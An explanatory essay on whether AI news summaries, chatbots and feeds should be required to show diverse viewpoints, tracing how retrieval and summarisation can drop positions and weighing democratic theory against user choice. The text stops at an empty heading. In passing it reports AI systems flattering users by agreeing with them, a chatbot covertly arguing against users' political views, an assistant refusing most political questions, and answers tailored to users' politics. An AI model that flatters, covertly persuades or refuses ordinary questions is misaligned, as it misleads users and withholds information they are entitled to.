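# Should AI News Summaries and Feeds Be Required to Show Diverse Viewpoints?

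## How AI systems select and summarise the news

AI assistants are chatbots, search tools and agents that run on a large language model, a program that has learned to write from an enormous body of text. Well-known examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the short AI-written summaries that Google often puts above its search results. When someone asks an assistant about the news, it finds articles, selects material from them and writes an answer. Recommenders have chosen and ordered the items in feeds for years, and language models can now do that too.

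Newspaper editors also decide what their readers see, but a few technology companies now make such decisions for a very large public, using software that outsiders find hard to inspect. People disagree about what these companies owe that public. Some want them to have a duty to present diverse viewpoints. Others would leave the choice to users, put accuracy before balance, or keep governments from setting any standard of balance.

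### How many people get news this way

Few people get news from AI chatbots yet. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of people worldwide between 2025 and 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Oxford research centre's annual Digital News Report. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Among the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use is also above average among people who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), which the institute attributes partly to their greater interest in news.

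Most of that growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe. Weekly use did not rise in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. However, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). These results can both be right, since one survey asked about the past week and the other about general habit. Chatbots still trail far behind search engines (70%), news websites and apps (66%) and social media (59%), according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% of US adults had asked a chatbot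 about the autumn 2026 elections.

Chatbot figures miss people who read AI-written text without seeking it out. In the same August survey, 77% of US adults said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that the share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though some of that rise may be people noticing them more. Many of these summaries have nothing to do with news, and Google turns its own off for some news queries, particularly those about breaking stories. But the Reuters Institute found that they do appear for background questions about a story, and *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that Americans often use search to learn more about a story or check whether it is true. The share of Americans who at least sometimes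 read an AI-written account of public affairs is therefore probably well above 15%, though none of these surveys establishes the exact figure.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a city is about to vote on a rent cap, and a resident asks an AI assistant, "Does rent control work?" Thoughtful people disagree about the answer. Some believe caps keep tenants in homes they would otherwise lose. Others believe caps reduce the supply of rental housing because owners sell their properties or stop building. A third group favours mild caps that exempt new buildings, and expects these to protect tenants without reducing supply much. A fourth group sees the issue as mainly a moral one about what owners may do with their property or what claim tenants have to stay in their homes.

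The assistant may not search the web. OpenAI's 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, describes a system that can choose whether to respond with information from the web. Without a search, the answer comes from what the model learned in training, and the reader has no article to check it against. That could easily happen with rent control, an old subject that has been written about extensively.

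If the assistant does search, it rarely sends the user's own words. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Google's version, which it calls "query fan-out", issues several related searches across subtopics and data sources, according to its *AI features and your website*. Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, said in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode* that a language model first interprets the question, then generates the searches.

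Fan-out, in which an AI system turns a question into several search queries, can drop a viewpoint before the system fetches any pages. If a resident asks "Does rent control work?", the system might search for "rent control effect on housing supply" and "economists' views on rent control". These queries take "work" to mean more housing, which the resident never said, and partly leave out the argument about tenants keeping their homes. A third query on tenants' arguments would bring that position back, so the effect depends on which subtopics the model generates. The resident doesn't write these queries and may never see them.

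When ChatGPT's memory feature is on, the system may also use what it has stored about a person to rewrite the prompt as a search query. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* quotes OpenAI as saying this is done "to make the query better and more useful". If the resident mentioned last spring that she lets out two flats, her query could become "rent control impact on small landlords". This is arguably good service, but it also means that two neighbours who ask the same question before the same vote may get answers from different sets of articles without knowing it.

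The assistant then sends its queries to a search index, which returns a ranked list of pages. Another company may own the index. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT may send searches from business and university accounts to Microsoft's Bing. An assistant can't use a page that is missing from the index or ranked too low, so it may omit a tenants' union's argument simply because the union's website is neglected. OpenAI also gets some material through partnerships with news providers. Much of what the search returns isn't journalism. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed some 366,000 citations in AI search answers to questions of every kind and found that 9% pointed to news outlets.

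The system then picks passages out of the pages. Companies publish little about this step. *How AI Search Platforms Expand Queries with Fan-Out*, by the search-marketing agency iPullRank, finds it in a Google patent that also covers fan-out queries and the writing of summaries, though a patent describes a possible design and doesn't prove that Google uses it. Passage selection can produce a one-sided extract even from a fair article. For example, a long, balanced newspaper feature might describe a study of housing supply in its third paragraph and, in its nineteenth, quote a tenant who kept her flat. A query about supply would match the third paragraph, and the system would extract that passage without the tenant's account.

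The model then writes the summary. It usually gives a position less space and credibility before leaving it out altogether. The supply argument might get three sentences and the tenants' argument a clause that begins with "although". Verbs can also make one side sound more reliable, as when "economists found" and "activists claim" introduce evidence of the same quality. The summary can also reflect any lean the model picked up in training, or any tendency to agree with the person asking.

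Last, the assistant attaches links. OpenAI warns that its search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open a source and check that it supports the answer. Even flawless citations would cover only the claims in the text, so the resident could not use them to find out which pages the system retrieved but left out.

These losses compound. In an invented example, if a minority position had an 80% chance of getting through each of four independent steps, it would reach the reader about 41% of the time, even if nobody set out to suppress it. Unlike a newspaper page, a chatbot lets readers remedy this by asking follow-up questions, which is the most common use of chatbots for news in the Reuters Institute's survey (42% of users). The resident could ask what tenants' groups think, but only if she suspected that there was something to ask about.

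### Feeds and agents

A feed selects items without the user asking a question. The recommender gathers candidate posts or articles, scores each one for a particular user, and shows the highest scorers first. A language model doing the scoring can use the text of each item, for example to estimate how well a post fits the user's interests. If the resident has lingered over three posts from a landlords' association, a system that scores for interest will probably show a fourth, while the tenants' post is still in the feed but some three hundred places down.

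A feed can spread different viewpoints across several posts, so no single post has to include, for example, four views of rent control. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Reiter-Haas and Lex, 2025) suggests treating everything a user saw within a recent period as a list, then recommending the item that would add the most variety to it.

An agent that sends news without being asked each time runs something like the assistant's pipeline on its own schedule. The resident tells it once to keep her informed about housing, and from then on it uses a stored description of her interests instead of a new question. The agent also has to decide whether a development is worth interrupting her for. If it never mentions the tenants' march, she can't tell whether there was no news or the agent filtered it out.

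### One text instead of a list

A traditional search page returns a ranked list, which is fairly easy to diversify. Reiter-Haas and Lex describe a simple method that repeatedly swaps an item whose trait is over-represented for one whose trait is under-represented. This doesn't work for a summary, because the system recommends only a single item. The diversity has to be in the articles that feed the summary or in the content of its text. Reiter-Haas and Lex expect diverse sources to produce diverse content in most cases, so they would concentrate on the retrieval step. That seems a sensible place to start, but theirs is an idea paper with no experiment behind it yet. The rent control case suggests that diverse sources could still produce uniform content, since five outlets with different politics can each contribute a passage about housing supply.

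Space also limits how many viewpoints a summary can include. Adding a fourth viewpoint to a results page moves another link down one place, but a 150-word summary that gives four viewpoints equal room has fewer than 40 words for each. That is barely enough to state a view, let alone give a reason for it.

Readers who see ten headlines on a results page can tell that a dispute exists, even if they open none of them. A summary replaces that list with a single piece of smooth prose, which gives no sign when a viewpoint has been left out. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbot design, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) object to "a single, authoritative voice presented as a finished answer" and propose showing several personas side by side, each with its own perspective. They do not test such an interface on users.

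Readers can check a summary by opening its links. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people across 27 markets always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, against 19% from search and 17% from social media. These are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. Over four in ten chatbot news users therefore click through regularly, if their own reports are accurate. They are more likely than search users to do so to verify the news or learn about the source. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many people also said that they check AI answers, especially on health or politics. Checking can catch errors in what a summary includes, such as a false figure about rents, but a reader who opens every link may still not realise that the summary omitted an entire side.

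Someone who opens only the top search result gets one article's view of rent control, and a decent summary of three positions would serve that person better. Among people who use chatbots for news, 35% say they do so partly to compile stories from different outlets. Google says its AI summaries have led people to visit a greater diversity of websites on complex questions, but that is the company's own account, and people who visit more websites do not necessarily see more positions.

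### What "diverse" can mean

*Viewpoint diversity* is the range of distinct positions on an issue that a summary, answer or feed presents, and the weight each one gets. An answer that covers the supply argument and the tenants' argument at similar length is more diverse than one with three paragraphs on the first and a clause on the second. Viewpoint diversity is hard to quantify.

*Source diversity* is the range of outlets and owners the material comes from. It can be high while viewpoint diversity is low, as when an answer cites six separately owned newspapers that all opposed the rent cap. The reverse also happens, as when one newspaper prints essays for and against the cap.

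*Exposure diversity* is the range of views a person actually sees, as opposed to the range available. If the tenants' case appears only behind the fifth link and the resident never opens it, her exposure is the same as if the link were missing. A company could therefore meet a rule about sources without widening anyone's exposure.

Media policy has two older terms for where variety should be found. *Internal pluralism* means diversity within a single outlet or system, as when a broadcaster invites both a landlord and a tenant to debate the rent cap. *External pluralism* means diversity across many competing outlets or systems, each of which may be one-sided, as in a town with one conservative newspaper and one socialist one. Applied to AI, internal pluralism would mean that every assistant gives the main positions on rent control in its own answers, while external pluralism would allow an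 assistant to lean towards landlords as long as others lean elsewhere. Some external pluralism already exists, at least in sources. Yang found that models from different companies cite quite different news outlets, though all of them draw heavily on a few. But people could see both newspapers' headlines on the newsstand, whereas someone who habitually uses one assistant doesn't see what the others would have told her.

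## The case for a duty to present diverse perspectives

The case for a duty comes mostly from democratic theory, and much of it is older than chatbots. Its strongest version runs as follows:

1. Citizens need to meet views that compete with their own.
2. A few AI systems increasingly decide which views people meet.
3. Neither the market nor users' own requests reliably supply the range.
4. The companies that run these systems therefore owe it to the public to supply it.

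### Why people need to meet opposing views

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave three reasons for letting people hear an unpopular opinion. The opinion may be true. If it is false, arguing against it keeps the accepted opinion from becoming a "dead dogma" that people repeat without knowing the grounds for it. Most often, Mill thought, each opinion is partly true. Rent control could easily be such a case, since a cap might both keep current tenants in their homes and discourage building.

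But Mill was attacking censorship, and an assistant that leaves out the tenants' union doesn't censor it, since the union's website is still there. A rule against silencing a view doesn't by itself require anyone to show it. Mill's reasons partly support such a requirement, because they mostly concern what happens in the listener's mind, and he noted that arguments have no effect on a mind until someone puts them before it. He also considered the objection that ordinary people needn't hear the other side as long as experts have. He compared this to the Catholic Church, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them while the laity took the answers on trust. If an assistant retrieves articles on both sides of rent control and reports only a verdict, the resident is in much the same position as the laity.

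Cass Sunstein (2018), a law professor at Harvard, argues in *#Republic* that a democracy needs more than freedom from censorship. He says people should often come across material they would not have chosen, and most citizens should have many experiences in common. Otherwise, he expects like-minded groups to drift towards extremes and struggle to understand one another. In *A prison of our own design*, Sunstein (2017) adds that freedom requires conditions in which people can form their preferences freely as well as satisfy them. For example, a landlord who has only ever read other landlords' posts, even if she chose every one, has had little chance to find out whether she would think differently after reading other views.

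Some theorists think this asks too much. Jesper Strömbäck, quoted in Natali Helberger's *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), holds that expecting people in general to keep up with the news and take part in public life is "to demand too much". On this view, citizens can read what they like as long as they know enough to vote. That is a good reason not to push housing policy on someone who wants football news, but it doesn't apply much to the resident, who has asked about the rent cap and is about to vote on it.

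Michael Schudson, replying to Sunstein in *Boston Review*, objected that shared experience also comes from everyday life, where it may even be growing. That seems right, but everyday life seems less likely to expose people to each other's arguments. A landlord can ride the same bus as tenants and send children to the same school for years without hearing why the tenants want a rent cap.

### How much AI systems decide

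The claim that AI systems decide what people see is still fairly weak for chatbots. Hardly anyone relies on them as a main source of news, and those who do use them for news tend to have plenty of other sources. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use them, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day.

The claim is much stronger for feeds. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used way of getting news, ahead of television and news organisations' own sites and apps, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026). Recommenders order much of what people see there.

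Supporters of a duty can reply that assistants are heading the same way. Among people who use chatbots for news, 24% say chatbots are the first place they go for most things. Selection inside these tools is also quite concentrated. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports on a study of four AI tools by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, which found that on average 34% of each tool's citations to journalism went to a single news brand. One brand can publish several viewpoints, so this is evidence about who chooses what readers see, not about how many viewpoints they see. Still, it would be odd to wait until most people depend on assistants before asking what their makers owe. It would be sensible for the duty to grow with a system's reach, so that a start-up with a few thousand users owes very little.

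### Whether the market or users would supply the range

In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted "the Daily Me", a news package that each reader would design for herself. Sunstein fears that people who control what they see will mostly choose what they already agree with, and that algorithms will make the same choices for them. But he concedes that many people are curious about opposing views and that most online browsing takes place on mainstream sites, and he says his central claims are about ideals rather than what people actually do.

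The market has supplied variety before. One early reply to Sunstein in *Boston Review* pointed out that in March 2001 Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45% of the internet audience, and that these portals gave people the unplanned encounters he wanted. Sunstein also argues on economic grounds that people consume too little information because some of the benefit goes to others. A well-informed voter, for example, helps her neighbours but gets no reward for it. A book review from the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, doubted that this matters much in practice, since one person's failure to read the news doesn't stop anyone else from reading it. That is fair when people act alone, but the result of a vote on, say, a rent cap depends on how everyone votes.

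The argument is stronger for AI summaries than for either of these. Users who don't know that a position is missing can't tell whether a rival assistant would have served them better, so a company may gain few customers by broadening its answers. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they wanted more depth or explanation, but companies can meet that demand with a longer account of one side.

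The supply of viewpoints also depends on factors unrelated to what readers want. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that the BBC, Britain's most popular and most trusted news outlet, appeared in none of ChatGPT's answers to IPPR's news queries. IPPR attributes differences like this to a mix of licensing deals, blocks and unclear rules on access, according to *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed* on the trade site journalism.co.uk. The Guardian has a deal with an AI company, while the BBC has chosen to restrict access. Whatever their merits, these decisions were not based on which views voters need.

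These points make it unwise to rely on the market, which is enough to make the case for a duty, even though they don't prove that the market always fails.

### Why the companies would owe it

Helberger argues that the power to guide what people see brings new responsibilities. She is writing about news organisations that run recommenders, but her reasoning also applies to AI companies that do the same work. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* describes AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices".

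In most democracies, newspapers may be as partisan as they like. The best argument for holding AI assistants to a stricter standard is that a newspaper's readers usually know its politics. Someone who buys a conservative paper expects conservative editorials, whereas a general-purpose assistant presents its answer on rent control as simply the answer. Supporters of a duty should therefore accept that a company openly selling a socialist or conservative assistant would owe its users much less balance than OpenAI owes users of ChatGPT.

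Perhaps public broadcasters could provide the range of viewpoints instead. In an interview with Harvard Law School, Sunstein called subsidies for them "pretty reasonable". But a public broadcaster can't reach people through an assistant that doesn't cite it, so this would work only if broadcasters and AI companies cooperated.

In the same interview Sunstein said that Facebook has public responsibilities and that government should stay out of censorship. In *#Republic* he does not suggest that government should force people to see things they want to avoid. On this view, a company can owe the public something that the law need not enforce. Even if all four steps of the argument hold, they establish only a moral duty. To turn that duty into law, supporters would also have to show that a government can write and enforce the rule without favouring its own side, a persistent worry about the old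 US fairness doctrine for broadcasters.

### Four kinds of democracy, four kinds of diversity

Helberger shows that the range of viewpoints a feed should offer depends on what one thinks democracy is for. She describes four types of recommender, each suited to a different model of democracy, and the same feed would rate very differently under each model.

Imagine that in the week before the vote, the resident's feed contains twelve posts that take a position on the rent cap. Nine oppose it, two support it, and one favours a mild cap that exempts new buildings. Across the city, half of people support the cap, a quarter oppose it, and a quarter want the mild version. None of the posts comes from lodgers who pay in cash without a contract, whom the cap would not protect.

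In the *liberal* model, democracy rests on individual freedom and on spreading power widely. The resident's feed is acceptable if it reflects her own choices, if she can change its settings, and if nobody has deliberately excluded an opinion. She needs basic facts about the vote but could get them elsewhere. A liberal would worry more about whether the landlords' association had paid for the nine posts, or whether the company had pried into her private data to select them. Helberger suggests that a narrow feed can be an "expertise bubble" that helps someone master a subject she cares about.

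In the *participatory* model, citizens should take an active part in politics, and the recommender should represent the main viewpoints in society proportionally. That would mean about six posts for the cap, three against and three for the mild version. The feed should also include background material and posts that move people to act, in a variety of styles, including emotional ones.

*Deliberative* democrats hold that citizens form their views by reasoning with people who disagree. They would want equal space for each position, with four posts each, preferably in a calm tone and with opposing arguments side by side. Personalisation can help here, though it is usually blamed for narrow feeds. If the resident has read nine posts about housing supply, the system can use that history to pick the tenants' argument she is least likely to have seen.

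The *critical* model gives priority to people who tend to be ignored in public debate. Even a split of four, four and four would not satisfy it, because the lodgers are still absent. A critical recommender would put their posts near the top, however unpopular or angry they were. Mill leans slightly this way, since he thought that on the great open questions of politics, whichever opinion is in the minority deserves extra encouragement.

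Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for diverse recommendations. Her list may also be incomplete. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that this field draws too heavily on liberal and deliberative thinking and neglects agonism, which treats political conflict as a lasting part of democracy rather than a problem to resolve.

Engineers can already build the choice between models into software. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (Hardy, Padó and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts features of the next article a user would read, such as its political leaning, sentiment and framing. It then reverses some of those features, with a probability the designer sets, before searching for articles. The higher the probability, the further the feed moves from the user's habits. However, the paper summarises the participatory model as the one that challenges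 users' views, while Helberger ties challenge mainly to the deliberative model, so two teams could adopt the same label and build different feeds. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) addresses the related problem of assessing diversity in news recommendations.

This makes a rule hard to draft. Under a law that only required companies to be "diverse", a company could choose the liberal reading and leave the nine landlord posts where they are. Specifying proportions would avoid that, but it would also write into law one side of a dispute about democracy that philosophers have not resolved.

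### From disclosure to a guarantee

A duty could range from publishing a list of sources to following a rule about every sentence an assistant writes. The argument gives good support to requiring disclosure, risk assessment and an option to see diverse viewpoints. It also supports showing diverse viewpoints by default in some cases, but not guaranteeing them in every answer.

A company could publish which outlets its assistant draws on, which ones it pays and which ones it can't access. Sunstein suggested something similar for media companies in his 2001 essay *The Daily We*. Those that did not volunteer information about how far they promote democratic goals might face disclosure requirements, though not regulation. IPPR has recommended "nutrition labels". Many readers would ignore them, but journalists and researchers could use them to compare assistants, which users can't easily do. Disclosure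 also works under any of Helberger's models, because a company can publish its mix of sources before anyone agrees on what the mix should be.

A duty to assess risk would require a company to put, say, several hundred contested questions to its own system, record which positions go missing, and fix the worst gaps. The company could find, for example, that its searches on rent control never return anything from a tenants' group, which no individual user could notice. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large services to assess society-wide harms. The company would have to choose a standard for judging what is missing, and it should disclose that standard.

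A service could offer a diverse option, such as a button under an answer that brings up other positions or a setting for the whole feed. Even liberals can welcome this, because Helberger's liberal recommender lets people choose how it selects items for them. But the people who press the button will probably be those who already suspect that there is another side.

If diversity were the default, the assistant or feed would present the main positions unless the user switched this off. If people rarely ask for views they don't know about, a default would reach people whom an opt-in setting would miss, without forcing anything on them. Liberals will distrust the nudge, while participatory and deliberative democrats will want it. The case is strongest for very widely used systems and for questions people are about to vote on. Someone would still have to decide which questions are contested and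 what counts as a separate position on each. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) identifies 15 concepts that researchers use to capture perspectives in text, so a legal definition would not be easy to write.

**A guarantee of diverse perspectives in every answer** would apply even to questions with no opposing side, such as "When is the vote?" Mill himself exempted mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. He also insisted that people hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them and will do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers. An assistant under a strict guarantee would probably write the tenants' case itself, in the same even tone as the rest of the answer, and add it at the end. Quoting the tenants' union and linking to the rest of its argument would come much closer to what Mill wanted.

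## The case for leaving the choice to users

Many people who oppose requiring diverse viewpoints think an assistant should do what its user wants. Others want variety as much as supporters of a requirement do, but expect it to come from many competing assistants and feeds rather than from balance inside each one. A person can easily hold both views, and both depend on what it means for a user to want something.

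### An assistant that works for its user

Suppose the resident asks an assistant to help her write to the council against the rent cap. If it adds three paragraphs on the tenants' case, it has done the job badly, like a lawyer who argues for the other side. It has also treated her as someone whose reading needs supervision, which invites the charge of paternalism, or overruling a competent adult for her own good.

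OpenAI holds a similar view. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the thinking behind the company's public description of how its models should behave. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If the models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of the social good, the company "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a model that starts with the ethics of tobacco breaks the rules.

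OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and respect for human agency. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That value could favour showing more viewpoints, for much the same reason Sunstein gives.

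The view is also much weaker when the resident asks an open question such as "Does rent control work?" She hasn't asked for one side, so leaving out the tenants' argument doesn't serve her. OpenAI's rules, at least as the company described them in March, partly reflect this. A model may infer a user's preferred tone from context, but it should give up objectivity only when explicitly told to, so that the change is visible. It could therefore write a one-sided letter on request, but shouldn't lean towards the landlords' side because she sounds like a landlord. OpenAI's models don't yet fully meet this target. The target is quite close to the diverse default that supporters of a duty want, and much of the remaining disagreement is about who sets the default.

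### Variety from competing assistants

The second view is external pluralism applied to AI. Its best-known form is *middleware*, third-party software that sits between a platform and its users and ranks posts for them. One user might choose a feed from a civil rights organisation and another a family-friendly one. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that scholars also expect middleware to make it harder for governments to suppress speech, because they would have to pressure thousands of independent feeds rather than a handful of platforms. Requiring every assistant to follow one official idea of balance would also risk shared error, since they would all omit whatever that idea omitted.

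*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives this view some mathematical support. Suppose the resident cares equally about housing supply and tenants' security. One assistant gives supply 90% of the weight, and another gives it 10%. Neither suits her, but an equal mix matches her values exactly. If a user's values lie in or near the set of all possible mixes, called the *convex hull*, competition between the assistants can serve her about as well as one that shared her values perfectly.

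The condition matters a lot because if every assistant gave supply at least 70% of the weight, no mix of them would reach her 50%, however many there were. In the paper's tests, variations on a single prompt soon produced enough spread to approximate a given set of values, but the tests used film recommendations and ethical judgements, which may be easier to cover than politics. Real assistants differ in how they handle political questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six of them and found that Claude refused most users, while Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

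### What it means to want something

The resident might open every landlord's post about the rent cap and none from tenants, yet say she wants to hear both sides. A company that promises to give her what she wants could mean at least four things.

The feed could go by her clicks, in which case it should drop the tenants' posts. Economists call this revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

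In one mathematical model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful one. When a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. Suppose that after each post there is a one in five chance that a user's thoughtful self has had enough. If that self alone were in control, she would stop after five posts on average. But if four posts in five tempt her impulsive self, she will read another four on average before she stops. The company running the feed sees nine posts instead of five and concludes that she is having a better time, though the last four were worth nothing to her. It could make this mistake even if it cared only about her welfare.

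Asking users to rate posts as soon as they see them would remove some of the impulsiveness. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed each of 806 Twitter users about twenty tweets from their feeds and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Users rated the political tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm lower than the political tweets in a chronological feed. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by rating, the feed became less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

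The resident's ratings might therefore give her a more pleasant feed that still has no tenants in it. But this isn't inevitable, because the study used only twenty tweets per person, which may have left few civil posts from the other side to promote. When the researchers instead used hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets, users didn't see more tweets from their own side.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, would instead go by *considered preferences*, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. If the resident means what she says, her feed should include tenants' posts despite her clicks. But nobody can observe what she would choose under those conditions. A company could attribute almost any wish to her and call it considered, which would be paternalistic.

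Finally, she may have *wishes about her own habits*. She might enjoy posts that mock the tenants' union and wish that she didn't, as a smoker can want a cigarette and also want to lose the craving. This could justify something firmer than a mixed feed, such as a system that holds back the tenth landlord post until she has read one from a tenant. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, imagines "Attention Guardians", agents that learn people's values by talking with them and could be modestly paternalistic, as long as they are open about it. If she asked for such a system and can turn it off, it is hard to see an objection.

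What the resident says she wants should generally count for more than what she clicks, since a click can be a reflex. But people may say they want both sides only because it sounds respectable. The participants in the Twitter study favoured their own side even when they stopped to rate each tweet, so that preference probably isn't all impulse. The sensible course is to take the resident at her word, show her some tenants' posts, and let her change her mind. For a user like her, the objection to paternalism supports a diverse feed, because a feed that follows her clicks ignores what she asked for.

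### Controls that users could have

The social network Bluesky already lets people choose their feeds. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes how a user finds a feed through friends or a search tool, pins it to a bar in the app, and swipes between it and her other feeds. People outside the company design and host these feeds. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's software, which returns a ranked list of posts. Zhou and colleagues analysed 88,302 feeds and interviewed 24 creators. Nearly all the feeds work by matching keywords, so one built around "rent control" would collect posts from both landlords and tenants without anyone defining balance. Others are more selective, such as a news feed that accepts posts only from a vetted list of organisations.

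Writing such rules takes some skill, and a few of the creators admitted they didn't fully understand their own rules. Language models could make this much easier. Lazar and colleagues propose recommenders that store a user's preferences in ordinary language. The resident could write "show me the best tenants' arguments, but nothing abusive", edit this later, and ask why a particular post appeared.

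Steering a feed through clicks takes far more work than typing a one-sentence instruction. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who wants one kind of content but spends longer on another. Suppose the resident spends three times as long on each landlord's post she opens as on each tenant's. Even if she opens every tenant's post, an algorithm that maximises her time on the feed will favour landlords until she opens fewer than a third of their posts. To change what it shows her, she would have to keep skipping posts she enjoys.

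The equivalent in an assistant is a viewpoint setting, with options such as "the main positions", "the strongest case against my view" or "argue as a tenant would". Users can already ask for any of these, so a visible setting would mostly help people who hadn't thought of asking.

Ghosh and colleagues propose side-by-side personas that would give users several answers at once. Their research agenda lists eight decisions for designers, including how many personas appear, how much they differ, and who picks them. Role-playing games typically keep players engaged with three to five active characters, which suggests a rough limit. The mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher. These might be the wrong personas for a question about rent control, since the Skeptic and the Optimist could spend the whole conversation on housing supply. A landlord, a tenant, a builder and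 a lodger would probably disagree about more issues.

Who picks the personas matters even more. Ghosh and colleagues warn that users who choose their own may invite only disagreement they find comfortable. The resident could pick a tenant who opposes the cap and feel that she had heard from tenants. If the company picks, it could choose personas that favor one side, and an experiment Ghosh and colleagues cite found that several AI agents shift people's opinions more than one does. Researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated metrics or expert ratings, so little is known about how ordinary users would use them over months.

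Portability would let users take their preferences with them when they change assistants. An assistant that has learned over a year that the resident lets out flats, dislikes long answers and wants both sides is hard to leave, even for a better one. If it stored this information as plain text, she could in principle give the file to a competitor. The file would reveal a lot about her, so she would need control over who reads it. The law has made only a small start on the related problem of making services work together. Lazar and colleagues note that the EU's requirement covered only messaging apps and that the US ACCESS Act was still a proposal.

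### Whether choice is enough

Lazar and colleagues report that when platforms give users controls over their feeds, typically only a small minority use them. Bluesky makes choosing a feed unusually easy, but among its custom feeds with at least one subscriber, the median feed has three, and only 121 have more than 1,000. These figures count likes as subscriptions, so they miss people who use a feed without liking it. Even so, leaving the choice to users probably means that whoever sets the default makes it for most of them.

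Someone who never opens the settings may be happy with the default. Defenders of user choice can also make choosing easier. The assistant could ask once, when the resident first raises a contested question, whether she would like a short verdict or the main arguments on each side. Lazar and colleagues admit that there is no easy solution to the burden on users, and a question before every answer would soon become a nuisance. But asking once seems worth the trouble, and her answer would show more about what she wants than a month of clicks.

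The market also has few suppliers. In *Lecture II* (2024), Lazar says that nothing about these agents implies a monopoly, but concedes that the existing platforms are the most likely to build them. Open models and cheaper computing make it easier for small firms to compete, but an assistant still needs a search index, and rivals that draw on similar sources may be less different than they appear. Concentration can return even in an open system. On Bluesky, where anyone may build a feed, one outside tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024. Volunteers run most of the feeds and lack Bluesky's detailed data on users' behaviour.

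Customers who notice a bias can switch to a competitor. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with a chatbot that argued against users' views on a universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. The chatbot barely changed their opinions, and the paper points out that manipulation can drive away users who detect it. Omissions are harder to notice, but the independent audits the paper suggests would help, because an auditor can put the same question to every assistant and publish what each one leaves out. People who favour user choice therefore have a good reason to support mandatory disclosure, even if they oppose any rule about balance.

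The hardest objection to answer is the earlier one about voting, that the resident's tenants also have to live with the results of what she reads. Lazar and colleagues make the related argument that someone may want a healthy public debate but have no button in their feed to press for it, so a system that adds up individual choices will miss a value most of its users share.

Defenders of choice can answer that voters have always been free to read one newspaper or none, and that democracies don't make people study the other side before they vote. That is a strong reply to forcing viewpoints on the resident against her instructions, but a weaker one to a diverse default that she can switch off. The city could also inform voters without involving their assistants, for example by posting every household a leaflet with the case for the cap on one side and the case against it on the other.

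## The case for accuracy before balance

People who put accuracy before balance hold that a news system should give its readers the truth, and give each position weight in proportion to the evidence for it. They worry that a duty to present diverse viewpoints would produce *false balance*, which means presenting a poorly supported claim as if it were as well supported as the opposing one. A leaflet that gives equal space to the cases for and against a rent cap is fair to voters, but a leaflet that treated the question of whether vaccines cause autism the same way would mislead them.

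### How false balance misleads people

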